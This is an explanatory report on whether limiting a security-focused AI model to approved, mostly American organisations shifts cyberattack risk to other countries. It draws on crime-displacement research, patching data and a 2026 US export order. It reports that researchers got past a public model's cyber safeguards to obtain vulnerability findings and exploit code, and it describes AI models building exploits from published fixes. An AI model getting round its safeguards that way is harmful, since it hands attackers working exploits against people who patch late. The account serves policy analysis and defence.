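# Displacement of cyber risk when powerful security AI is restricted to some countries

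## What displacement is and how restricted AI could cause it

When one country gains a strong defence against computer attacks, attackers may turn to less-defended countries, meaning those whose organisations are on average easier to break into. Whether this happens became a practical question in 2026, when the American company Anthropic released its Mythos AI models only to approved users, most of them at first American organisations. These models find and exploit software flaws far better than earlier ones, and access to them may make the approved users harder to break into.

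A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use. To repair it, someone has to find it, the software's maker has to write a fix (a patch), and every organisation that runs the software has to install the patch. A model such as Mythos makes finding vulnerabilities faster. Organisations with access can search their own code and fix vulnerabilities before attackers discover them, while organisations without access have to search with weaker tools. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls for advanced AI, access to the strongest models is becoming part of a country's cyber defence, and the advantage goes to those who can get, afford and operate them.

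No published study appears to have measured whether the 2026 restrictions moved attacks from one country to another. The available evidence is a large literature on ordinary crime, a much smaller one on cybercrime, and some early data on the software of the firms that got Mythos.

### Displacement and its opposite

Criminologists speak of displacement when crime moves because the offender's first choice became harder or riskier. Crime can move in several ways, each with a counterpart online. A ransomware gang, which locks a victim's files and demands payment, might switch from American hospitals to hospitals in another country (a change of place), or from a large bank to the small firm that runs the bank's payroll (a change of target). It might hurry to use a flaw before the patch spreads (a change of timing), or stop exploiting flaws and trick employees into handing over their passwords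 (a change of method). Criminologists also count switches to another kind of offence, such as from burglary to shoplifting.

Only a change of place necessarily moves harm across a border. Other kinds of displacement, such as a change of method, matter because attackers can choose them instead of going abroad. For example, a gang that can still get into an American hospital's systems with a stolen password has little reason to look for targets in other countries.

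Diffusion of benefits, the opposite of displacement, occurs when protecting some targets also reduces attacks on unprotected ones. The criminologists Ronald Clarke and David Weisburd defined it in 1994 as the spread of a measure's "beneficial influence" beyond the places, people, crimes or hours it covers, a definition the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing still reproduces. Offenders may avoid a wider area because they don't know where the protection stops, or they may decide that the remaining opportunities are no longer worth the trouble. Software fixes can also protect more users directly, whatever attackers believe. If Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, a clinic in Nairobi can install the same repair as a bank in New York.

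### How often crime moves

Crime moves less often than most people assume. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, went through 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, the branch of crime prevention that changes the setting of a crime (locks, lighting, cameras, identity checks) and leaves the offender's character alone. Many of the evaluations looked for several kinds of movement, which gave 572 separate examinations. Displacement turned up in 26% of them and diffusion of benefits in 27%. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* gives the split by type:

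| What changed | Examinations | Displacement observed | Diffusion observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All types | 572 | 26% | 27% |

Displacement from one place to another is the type that matters most for countries, and for that type, diffusion appeared clearly more often than displacement. Displacement appeared more often than diffusion for every other type, though each was examined fewer times.

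There is less evidence on how much crime moved. Guerette and Bowers could weigh gains against losses in only 13 of the evaluations. Where crime did move to another place, the increase there tended to be smaller than the reduction from the measure, so on average the measure still reduced crime overall. Similarly, of 33 studies that the criminologist John Eck reviewed in 1993, only three reported substantial displacement.

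These percentages are a rough guide. Reviewers recorded whether the evidence was consistent with displacement, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing cautions that many of the underlying studies had designs too weak for a confident answer. Most studies looked for displaced crime close to the protected area. They miss offenders who move to a jurisdiction that supplies no data, or who switch to an offence that is hard to detect, such as internet fraud, the Center's own example. Cross-border cybercrime is hard to measure for both reasons.

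It also matters who bears the loss. If a measure prevents a hundred break-ins in one country and causes twenty in another, there are eighty fewer break-ins overall but twenty more in the second country. An evaluator can reasonably judge a police project within a single city by its net effect, but the second country's government will not judge the measure that way.

Street crime is less likely to be displaced the farther offenders would have to go, because they prefer areas, targets and techniques they know. It is doubtful that distance limits cybercrime as much. Ife, Davies and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Information Security and Environmental Criminology Research to Better Mitigate Cybercrime*, argue that cybercriminals can in effect move their operations for "free". Their example is a spammer who changes a server's address after it is blacklisted. This shows how easily attackers can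 move their own equipment. Switching to victims in another country is harder, because a convincing email needs the right language, and extortion needs some idea of what a victim can pay and a way to collect it. Still, these obstacles are small beside those a burglar would face in another country, so the base rates from street crime may well understate how readily online criminals move. Some direct measurements of displacement online come from denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it fails.

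### Protection that attackers can see

A burglar who sees an alarm on one house can rob the house next door instead. If alarms are hidden, he can't tell which houses have them, so every house carries some risk. Economists have tested this idea with Lojack, a small radio transmitter that installers hide in a car. When the owner reports a theft, the police or the company turn the transmitter on remotely and follow its signal.

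Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, studied the introduction of Lojack, a hidden car transmitter, in American cities. Any car owner could buy one, and no sticker showed which cars had it. Car theft fell sharply in central cities and more modestly in the rest of the state. Other crimes barely changed, so thieves do not seem to have switched to them. NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that theft rates fell by 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in Los Angeles and Long Beach after Lojack's introduction. These are before-and-after declines, and other causes may have contributed. Ayres and Levitt estimated that every three transmitters in central cities prevented one theft per year. Owners who paid for the device captured less than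 a tenth of the benefit, and nearly all the rest went to the area's car owners in general, including those with no transmitter.

In Mexico, Ford fitted Lojack to certain models for free in four states, and its distributors advertised which models had it. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, used insurers' theft records from 1999 to 2004 to study how thieves responded. Thefts of the protected cars fell by 48%, or about 119 a year. Thefts of the same models rose by about 22 a year in states outside the programme, so a little under a fifth of the prevented thefts had moved there. There was no clear evidence that thieves switched to other models. This is consistent with cars being stolen for spare parts, because a buyer who needs a door for a Ford Windstar can't use one from another model.

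The device was the same in both countries. What differed was whether thieves could tell which cars had it.

Mythos lies between the two cases. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) records that Anthropic named the twelve launch partners of Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive use of the model, but not the roughly 150 organisations it added in June 2026. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a given company has searched its code with Mythos. If a restriction follows national borders, attackers can tell much more easily who lacks access, because they need to know only where the victim is. They can also often scan a system remotely for outdated software, and learn from repeated failures in one country.

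### Criminals can switch countries, states often cannot

James Lewis, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), sorts attackers into the leading cyber powers, advanced criminals (mainly Russian-speaking) and everyone else. The advanced criminals have limited resources and prefer victims who are easy to hack and pay well, which have often been health care organizations. Security specialists call such attacks opportunistic because the attackers don't need a particular victim and can target a hospital abroad instead of one in Texas if it pays.

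To criminologists, an "opportunistic" offender is a casual one who usually gives up when the easy chance disappears, whereas career criminals and people who steal for money tend to look for another chance. Ransomware gangs choose their victims opportunistically, but they have the motive of career criminals, so they belong with the offenders whom criminologists expect to move to other targets.

A state that wants the plans of a particular fighter aircraft, or access to a rival's power grid, usually cannot get it by breaking into a third country. If the target improves its defences, the state's hackers are more likely to spend more or try another method than to switch countries. They may also attack through a supplier, which can move the attack to another country, for instance when an ally with weaker defences holds copies of the same documents. Some state hackers, especially North Korea's,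 steal money and choose victims much as criminals do.

Lewis adds that states hold back in peacetime for political reasons, avoiding attacks that could escalate into a larger conflict. He expects them to use newly found flaws first to plant hidden code for later. Such intrusions may go undetected in attack statistics for a long time, so if some of them moved to less-defended countries, the shift would be slow to appear.

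### A worked example

*Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2008), an earlier version of the Mexican study, models a thief who steals a car if the expected payoff, after allowing for the chance of failure and jail, at least covers the cost of the attempt. The same reasoning applies to a criminal choosing between two countries. The numbers here are illustrative and leave out the risk of arrest.

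Suppose a target in country A is worth 150 to an attacker, and attacks there succeed 20% of the time. A target in country B is worth 100, and attacks there succeed 25% of the time. An attempt costs 10 in A, where the attacker already works, and 13 in B, where the attacker may also have to pay for translation, perhaps, or a new way to collect payment. The expected gain from an attempt is the chance of success times the value of the target, minus the costs.

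| Situation | Expected gain in A | Expected gain in B | What attackers do |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.20 × 150 − 10 = 20 | 0.25 × 100 − 13 = 12 | Attack A |
| Only A hardens | 0.06 × 150 − 10 = −1 | 0.25 × 100 − 13 = 12 | Move to B |
| Fixes also reach B | 0.06 × 150 − 10 = −1 | 0.12 × 100 − 13 = −1 | Stop |
| AI then cuts the cost of an attempt to 4 | 0.06 × 150 − 4 = 5 | 0.12 × 100 − 7 = 5 | Attack both |

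At first, attackers prefer A because its victims are worth more, even though B is easier to break into. When only A strengthens its defences, nothing changes in B, where an attack still yields 12. But B's organisations suffer because A is no longer the better option for attackers.

Small improvements in A's defenses do not cause attackers to move. A remains the better target until the success rate of attacks there falls below about 14.7%, where both countries yield 12. Hardening A also does not always send attackers to B. If moving cost more than 15 instead of 3, an attack in B would lose money and the attackers would stop. A spy service might stay in A. If it values one ministry there at 1,000 and sees nothing of interest in B, it still expects 0.06 × 1,000 − 10 = 50 after A hardens, so it does not move.

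In the last row, attackers have AI. Attempts become cheap enough to be profitable in both countries, so attacks grow in both. An analyst who looked only at B would see a rise soon after A improved its defences and might mistake it for displacement, although no attack had moved. Displacement and growth from cheaper attacks can also happen together. If an attempt costs 4 and only A has hardened, A yields 5 and B yields 18. Attackers with limited staff would then concentrate on B, partly because A hardened and partly because every attempt became cheaper.

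Real data will contain this complication. Lewis expects tools like Mythos to bring more targets within criminals' reach and cause a surge in cybercrime. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI was already contributing to faster and larger attacks before Mythos appeared, but its effect on how often attacks happen was unknown, partly because better detection also raises the number of recorded attacks.

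### Whether the fixes reach country B

In the example, what happens to B depends on whether it gets the fixes. Mosk provides the first relevant measurements, comparing 13 American organisations that had Mythos with 267 Chinese firms that Anthropic's terms exclude. Relative to the Chinese firms, the organisations with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed. Many of these organisations make operating systems, browsers and network equipment used all over the world, so much of this work can protect people far from the United States. The teams that maintain versions of the Linux operating system had no access to the model, but they passed the fixes on as quickly as before, in a median of one day.

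Some defenders also moved. Independent researchers, who earn bounties by reporting flaws to software makers, did not get access to Mythos. After the launch, those who had worked only on the favoured firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other vendors' code. This displacement helps the unprotected vendors.

Other fixes protect only the organization that makes them and its customers, as when a bank repairs its own payment system. Even a patch released to everyone protects only the systems on which it is installed. Mosk observed when software makers and Linux teams released fixes but could not see when users applied them. The time between a fix's publication and its installation, known as the patch gap, gives attackers an opening because the published fix also shows them where the flaw was. A country where many users are slow to install patches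 could therefore be more exposed after a burst of American repairs, at least for a while.

The data on exploitation do not settle the matter either. Among flaws in the favoured firms' products, the share that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds relative to Chinese firms, while the number exploited did not change. Much of that fall occurred because the number of disclosed flaws more than doubled. The extra disclosures did not bring extra exploitation, which is good news. But the figures do not record how many organisations attackers entered through each flaw or which countries those organisations were in.

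### Five tests for displacement

A claim of displacement combines several claims, all of which must be true, so each case, old or new, has to pass five tests.

1. The protected side became harder to attack. Access to a model or a new law is not enough by itself. Attacks have to fail more often or cost more, as they do in country A when the success rate drops from 20% to 6%.

2. Attackers could tell. They may have read an announcement, scanned the systems or learned from their own failures. If they cannot distinguish protected targets from unprotected ones, the likelier side effect is a general fall, as with Lojack in American cities.

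3. They could move cheaply. For a criminal this depends on language, payment channels and knowledge of the new victims. A spy service that wants one particular secret may have nowhere else to go.

4. The other side stayed weak. If the same fixes arrive there and people install them in time, the attackers gain nothing by moving.

5. Attacks there rose more than they otherwise would have. This is the hardest test, because attacks may be rising everywhere and detection may be improving. A simple comparison between the protected and the unprotected country makes it harder still, since it counts every attack that moved twice, once as a fall in the first country and once as a rise in the second. Gonzalez-Navarro avoided that error in Mexico by comparing thefts in each state with that state's own earlier trend.

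## Project Glasswing: a security model for a chosen few, April to June 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a general-purpose AI model, on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. The company attributes the model's hacking ability to its skill at writing and reasoning about code. According to the launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious zero-day vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in FFmpeg, which many programs use to play video, and automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching it. The model found nearly all of these flaws without human guidance, and it wrote many exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break in.

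The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Mythos Preview hacking puzzles in which the solver breaks into a system and retrieves hidden text. It solved 73% of expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI also built a simulated company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In May, a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, according to Shah (2026), *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The newer version also solved a second simulation, of industrial systems, that the April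 version had failed to solve.

The simulated networks had no staff watching for intruders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a way in, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. This matters for less-defended countries, which have more networks that are small and weakly defended.

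In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, security expert Bruce Schneier rejects the idea that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models. AISI's comparison suggests that Mythos was ahead in April, at least at carrying out attacks. But OpenAI soon launched GPT-5.5, which had similar abilities and a larger group of trusted users, according to the Financial Times' *Anthropic to expand Mythos access to more than 15 countries*.

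Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because attackers could use its skills too. A public release would need safeguards that block dangerous requests, and Anthropic believed no developer, itself included, had strong enough safeguards. Such safeguards are hard to build because a defender and an attacker may both ask a model to find the flaws in the same program.

### Who got access

Project Glasswing started with twelve named members, all headquartered in the United States: Anthropic; the software and cloud companies Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services; the device and chip makers Apple, NVIDIA and Broadcom; the network and security firms Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the non-profit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received the model, for a total of about 50. The Financial Times describes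 this first group as largely American. Until shortly before June, AISI was the only known user outside the United States.

On 2 June, Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations in over 15 countries to the project (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). This raised the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Some reports mistakenly give 150 as the total.

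Anthropic did not name the countries, but a person familiar with the matter listed fourteen for the Financial Times: Canada, Australia, New Zealand, France, Germany, Italy, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Spain, Belgium, Sweden, India, Japan and South Korea. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also got access, as did Samsung and the international payments network Swift.

Twelve of the fourteen countries are treaty allies of the United States or, like New Zealand, belong to the Five Eyes intelligence partnership. The other two are Switzerland and India, and India is the only one of the fourteen that is not a high-income country. The list includes no country in Africa or Latin America, though it may be incomplete.

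Anthropic seems to have chosen the new members more for the reach of their software than for their need. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic made these choices itself, in consultation with the US government, until an export order later in June removed its control over some of them. In October 2026 it began moving Glasswing members into a larger programme that security professionals can apply to join.

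### From a discovered flaw to an installed fix

Suppose a Glasswing member finds a flaw in a piece of open-source code (code anyone can read and reuse) that thousands of products contain. The member reports the flaw privately to the code's maintainers, who are often volunteers. The maintainers check the report, write a fix and publish a new version. Companies whose products contain the code then have to adopt that version, and each hospital or ministry that runs such a product has to install the update. None of these later users needs access to Mythos.

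Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library used in billions of devices, that would have let an attacker run a convincing copy of a bank's website. The maintainers have fixed it. Anthropic's public list of findings also includes a high-severity flaw in DHIS2, which health ministries in many low- and middle-income countries use to collect health data. Those ministries can benefit from the discovery without being members, but each must update its own system.

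By 22 May, the members had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in their own software, according to Anthropic's first progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic did not say how many of these the members had fixed. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 flaws in its systems, 400 of them high- or critical-severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

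More is known about open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself. The engineer Alan Coopersmith (2026) recorded some of the May figures in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) published the November figures on the same dashboard.

| Stage, open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI models flagged a possible flaw | 23,019 | 37,966 |
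| Reviewers checked it | 1,752 (high and critical only) | 6,376 |
| Reviewers confirmed it | 1,587 (high and critical only) | 6,009 |
| Anthropic reported it to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Maintainers published a fix | 97 | 629 |
| Users installed the fix | Unknown | Unknown |

By November about one in eight of the reported flaws had a known fix, up from one in sixteen in May. The share among real flaws could be higher, because 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went to maintainers without outside review and may include false alarms. Anthropic warns that published fixes may not be widely installed, and it has no figure for how many have been.

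Finding flaws has become much easier than dealing with them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes. In May the company noted that most of its reports were recent, and maintainers customarily get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. It also noted that it was probably missing some unannounced fixes.

The age of the reports no longer explains much of why so many flaws lack a known fix. Even if all 629 fixes belonged to the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of those flaws would still have had no known fix more than five months later. The true share may be lower, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that many reports turned out to be duplicates, which the company stopped counting in November.

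Anthropic's figures also overstate how serious the flaws were. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Patrick Garrity (2026) of the security company VulnCheck compared the ratings of flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. Garrity also found that Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 fixes, while its detailed public record contained 202. Garrity still considers AI tools very useful for finding vulnerabilities.

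All these figures are counts of flaws and repairs. The first test for displacement requires evidence that attacks on Glasswing members now fail more often, which these figures don't provide.

### Shared software and private systems

A repair helps organisations in other countries only if they run the same software. When JPMorganChase repairs a program that only it runs, a bank in Lagos gains nothing, even if its own program contains a similar mistake.

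Companies can also repair their private code faster than maintainers repair open-source code, so some of the fastest gains stay inside the organisations that make them. In May Anthropic compared its open-source work with Claude Security, a product that lets businesses scan their own code with a publicly available model. Businesses used it to fix more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, while maintainers had fixed only 97 of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported. Anthropic attributed this mainly to businesses fixing their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers.

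Mythos has other private uses. At one member bank, it helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal had taken over a customer's email account. This protected the bank and its customer but produced no patch that other banks could install, so the criminal could try the same trick on a bank without the model.

How much a country gains from Glasswing depends on what software its organisations run. A ministry with current versions of Windows and Firefox gains a good deal. A tax website built by a local contractor gains only through its open-source components, and only if someone updates them. An office running a version of Windows that Microsoft no longer supports may gain nothing.

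### What attackers learn from a fix

Attackers can find a flaw by comparing the program before and after its fix and working out from the changed lines what was wrong. This used to take a specialist days or weeks. WannaCry, malicious software that spread around the world in 2017, struck 59 days after Microsoft published the relevant fix.

*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) examines how much faster AI models can turn published fixes into exploits. The researchers gave several models 18 published fixes for the part of Firefox that runs code from websites. Mythos Preview built working exploits for eight of the flaws, the first in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. Mozilla's fixes appear in its public code before they reach users, so an attacker who started as soon as the first of these fixes appeared would have had the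 exploit about 18 days before the corrected Firefox came out.

The team repeated the test with 21 fixes for the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. Mythos Preview produced eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at an average cost of about $2,000. Microsoft's service for managing updates typically takes seven days to send a fix to 90% of an organisation's computers.

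A real attack would be harder. The Firefox tests used the engine on its own instead of the full browser, and the Windows exploits work only for someone who already has access to the machine. Attackers also have to find victims and avoid detection.

They also did not have Mythos Preview. The best public model in the study, Claude Opus 4.8, built two Firefox exploits but no complete Windows exploit, even with its safeguards off. Withholding Mythos therefore kept the best tool for building exploits away from most attackers, at least for a while.

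Weaker tools are sometimes enough to write an exploit. A researcher named Anand used a language model to turn a published fix for React, a popular tool for building websites, into a working exploit in 30 minutes, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. Attackers were getting faster before Mythos appeared. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. In 2025 the median time between a vulnerability's publication and its entry in the catalogue fell from 8.5 to 5 days, according to Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report 2026*.

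A Glasswing fix does little harm to users who are slow to install it if attackers would soon have found the flaw anyway. But if the flaw might otherwise have stayed hidden for another 27 years, those users are worse off until they update. Mosk's early data showed no rise in the number of exploited flaws in members' products, which suggests that this harm was not yet widespread, though the data could not show how many organisations attackers had entered or where.

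### Who installs late

Estimates of the patch gap range from about a week to six months, largely because they cover different systems. The security company Acronis found that small and medium-sized businesses installed half of Microsoft's updates within 7.7 days in the second half of 2025, but the slowest tenth took at least 38.6 days (SecurityBrief Asia, *Slow patching leaves SMB endpoints exposed for weeks*, 2026). Edwards (2024), in *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog*, scanned the internet for flaws in CISA's catalogue and found that organisations took 175 days to fix half of them. That study covers whatever an organisation has connected to the internet, including machines its staff may have forgotten.

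The telecoms company Verizon studied more than 13,000 organisations in 2025. The median time to patch a vulnerability fully was 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier, according to CyberScoop. The organisations had fully fixed 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue, down from 38%. Verizon says organisations often have too many vulnerabilities to patch and too little time. The data predate the surge in AI-assisted discovery, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), so the backlog was already growing before Glasswing added to it. By May 2026, a single release from Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many fixes as usual.

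Differences in patching between countries do not simply follow wealth. In the Acronis data, the median delay for Microsoft updates ranged from about four days in the fastest country to nearly 15 in the slowest. Mexico was among the fastest, with Germany, Britain and Spain. In the scans reported in Bitsight's *Race to KEV Remediation*, German organisations had relatively many known-exploited flaws but fixed them fastest in Europe, while British ones had relatively few and fixed them slowly. Evidence on the poorest countries is thin. Edwards left out countries with too few organisations to measure, and Acronis's data came from machines running its software.

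Patching speed also differs by sector. Financial firms fix known-exploited flaws in about four months, 55 days faster than is typical worldwide, according to Bitsight's *CISA KEV performance in the Financial Sector*. The security company Tenable found that education, energy and transport had the longest delays in fixing a Cisco flaw that spies had exploited. Government bodies took 116 days on average to fix it, although US federal agencies had a deadline of seven days.

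Still, mandatory deadlines seem to help. Edwards found that the US agencies bound by CISA's deadlines were 63% more likely than other organisations to meet them. A government can impose such deadlines without access to Mythos.

Warnings alone may achieve little. In *Measuring Healthcare Data Leaks and Security Flaws at Internet Scale* (2026), researchers emailed the operators of 5,806 exposed healthcare systems around the world. Four weeks later, the number of medical-imaging servers open to the internet had fallen by only 1.64%. Many of the exposed systems needed a settings change rather than a patch, but a hospital that ignores a warning email may well ignore a software update too.

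Attackers can find unpatched systems in every country, including the United States. Glasswing's fixes would shift attacks abroad only if other countries installed them more slowly than American organisations do, and the published figures are too incomplete to establish that for most of the world.

### The case for a head start and the case against

Anthropic argues that abilities like those of Mythos will spread whatever the company does. On 2 June it forecast that many other AI companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months (December 2026 to June 2027), and that some might release them without safeguards. If so, defenders have little time to repair the most important software, and it makes sense to start with the organisations whose code the most people depend on. A public release would have given attackers the model before those repairs were ready.

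AISI's measurements support the idea that the time is short. In November 2025 it estimated that the cyber abilities of AI models were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

A head start is useful only if fixes reach users before it ends. By early November, five months after the forecast, seven in eight of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported still had no known fix. Members with paid security teams have probably fixed a larger share of the flaws in their own products, but there are no public totals.

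The opposing argument is that Project Glasswing left out those who most needed help. Anthropic conceded in June that its first group had few members from power, water, healthcare and communications. Most of the named launch partners were large technology companies that already had some of the best security teams in the world. Outside the United States, banks, regulators and governments lobbied for access, or at least for briefings on what the model had found, and some European officials complained openly. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need such tools, but in June about 200 organisations had access to this one.

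Anthropic's reasons were not purely technical. Its launch announcement called for the United States and its allies to keep a "decisive lead" in AI, so an outsider could reasonably suspect that who got access depended on nationality as well as on how widely an organisation's software was used.

Not every organization that needs help could benefit from the model, though. A small water company with no programmers could do little with a list of 300 possible flaws, when even experienced maintainers have asked for fewer reports. It would gain more from help installing updates, and Anthropic says it will gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the fixes installed. The objection is stronger for a large bank in a country without access, which has engineers who could use the model and private systems that no one else will repair. JPMorganChase could start searching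 its own code in April, while most of its foreign competitors had to wait.

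## The US export order of June 2026 and the release to American organisations only

Ten days after Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to more countries in June 2026, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreigners from its newest models. The controls lasted 18 days, but foreign partners waited longer for Mythos 5. The length of that wait matters because a lead of a few days for American organisations can hardly change where attackers go.

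### From the launch to the lifting of the controls

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 is for the general public, and its safeguards block many cybersecurity requests and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of Glasswing partners, in collaboration with the US government.

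Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. It covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. The order was an export control, a legal limit on supplying technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals. The law firm Greenberg Traurig knows of no earlier case in which the United States used such controls against a particular frontier AI model, according to its *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

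Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its customers faced the same difficulty. Greenberg Traurig warned that even indirect use could count as an export. An example would be a Canadian employee using a staff tool that an American company had built with Fable 5.

The order did not name the older Mythos Preview. According to the technology site Techzine, at least some of the roughly 200 Glasswing organisations kept access to it, including Dragos, which secures industrial systems. The EU agency ENISA had received an invitation to the project but then learned that it could no longer have access. Some American organisations therefore had an advantage over ENISA even while Mythos 5 was off.

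On 26 June the government cleared Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies, institutions and government agencies. Albergotti and Smith (2026) first reported the decision in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. In his letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the recipients "certain trusted partners", according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). The letter left the ban on Fable 5 in place.

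The clearance also made access depend on a person's employer instead of their nationality. Staff of the approved organisations could use Mythos 5 whatever their nationality, according to ITdaily's *Mythos van Anthropic mag opnieuw (een beetje) gebruikt worden*. The new rule allowed an Indian engineer at an approved American bank to use the model but excluded an American engineer at a bank in Frankfurt.

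The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 remained available only to the approved US organisations. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it was still coordinating with the government to restore access for its other partners, domestic and international.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
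| 9 June | General public | A small group of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | More than 100 approved US organisations |
| 1 July | General public | Approved US organisations, with foreign partners waiting |

### Why the government acted

The government had learned that researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing member, had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Using this method, they got the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. The administration feared that hostile actors could do the same, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). A report carried by Hiru News also describes a broader worry that military intelligence services in China, Russia and other countries of concern could misuse powerful AI.

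These fears had some basis. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, so anyone who got past all of Fable's cyber safeguards would have something close to Mythos 5, and Anthropic had made Fable available to hundreds of millions of people. Nobody had found a complete bypass, but Anthropic thought someone probably would eventually. A government that had just heard of one weakness could reasonably suspect there were worse ones.

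The reported weakness turned out to be minor. Anthropic tested eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, and all of them could write the same demonstration. Many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but the Commerce Department's own testing centre, CAISI, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

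Anthropic then trained an additional filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also more often blocks harmless requests during ordinary programming. This most hurts defenders who have only Fable, a group that in July included nearly every organisation outside the United States that wanted Anthropic's newest model.

The Amazon report does not explain why the order covered Mythos 5. Anthropic had removed some of that model's safeguards and relied on choosing its users carefully. Barring foreigners from Mythos 5 therefore shut out organisations that Anthropic had already vetted. The best argument for doing so is that a foreign government might force a vetted organisation to hand over its access, or that an insider might pass it on. This risk is greater in some countries than in others, but the June order treated China and Belgium the same.

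The government and Anthropic were also in a wider dispute. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after Anthropic refused to let it use the models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Bove, citing Politico, notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. The order gave no details of the security concern, so outsiders cannot easily judge how much the dispute contributed to the decision.

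### The security experts' letter

On 14 June Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, and other security leaders published an open letter asking Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to withdraw the order. By 16 June nearly 150 people had signed, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

SC Media reports that the signatories called Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. They argued that the Amazon technique had only let Fable check code for security problems, which defenders do every day, and that anyone could get the same help from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models or Kimi. A security company's chief executive told SC Media that such policies constrain defenders but not attackers.

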